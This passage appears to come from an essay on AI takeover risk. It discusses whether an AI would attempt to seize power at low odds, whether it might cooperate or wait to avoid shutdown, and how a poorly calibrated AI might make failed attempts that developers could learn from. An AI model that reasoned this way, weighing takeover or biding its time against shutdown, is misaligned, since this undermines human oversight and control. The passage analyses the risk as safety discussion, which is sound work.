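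It also matters whether an AI would try at such odds. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk assume the AI could take over the world very easily and in many ways. If it couldn't, whether to try becomes a much more complicated trade-off. An AI that knew it had a 1% chance of success and would probably be shut down if it failed might prefer to cooperate or wait.

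That calculation requires an AI to have a fairly accurate model of its own chances. Columbus sailed because he thought Japan was close, and he would have been much less likely to go if he had known the real distance. An AI with a poor world model would be less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but it might similarly make attempts that a better-informed AI would not. Most of these would fail, and developers who noticed them could learn from them while further attempts were still likely to fail.
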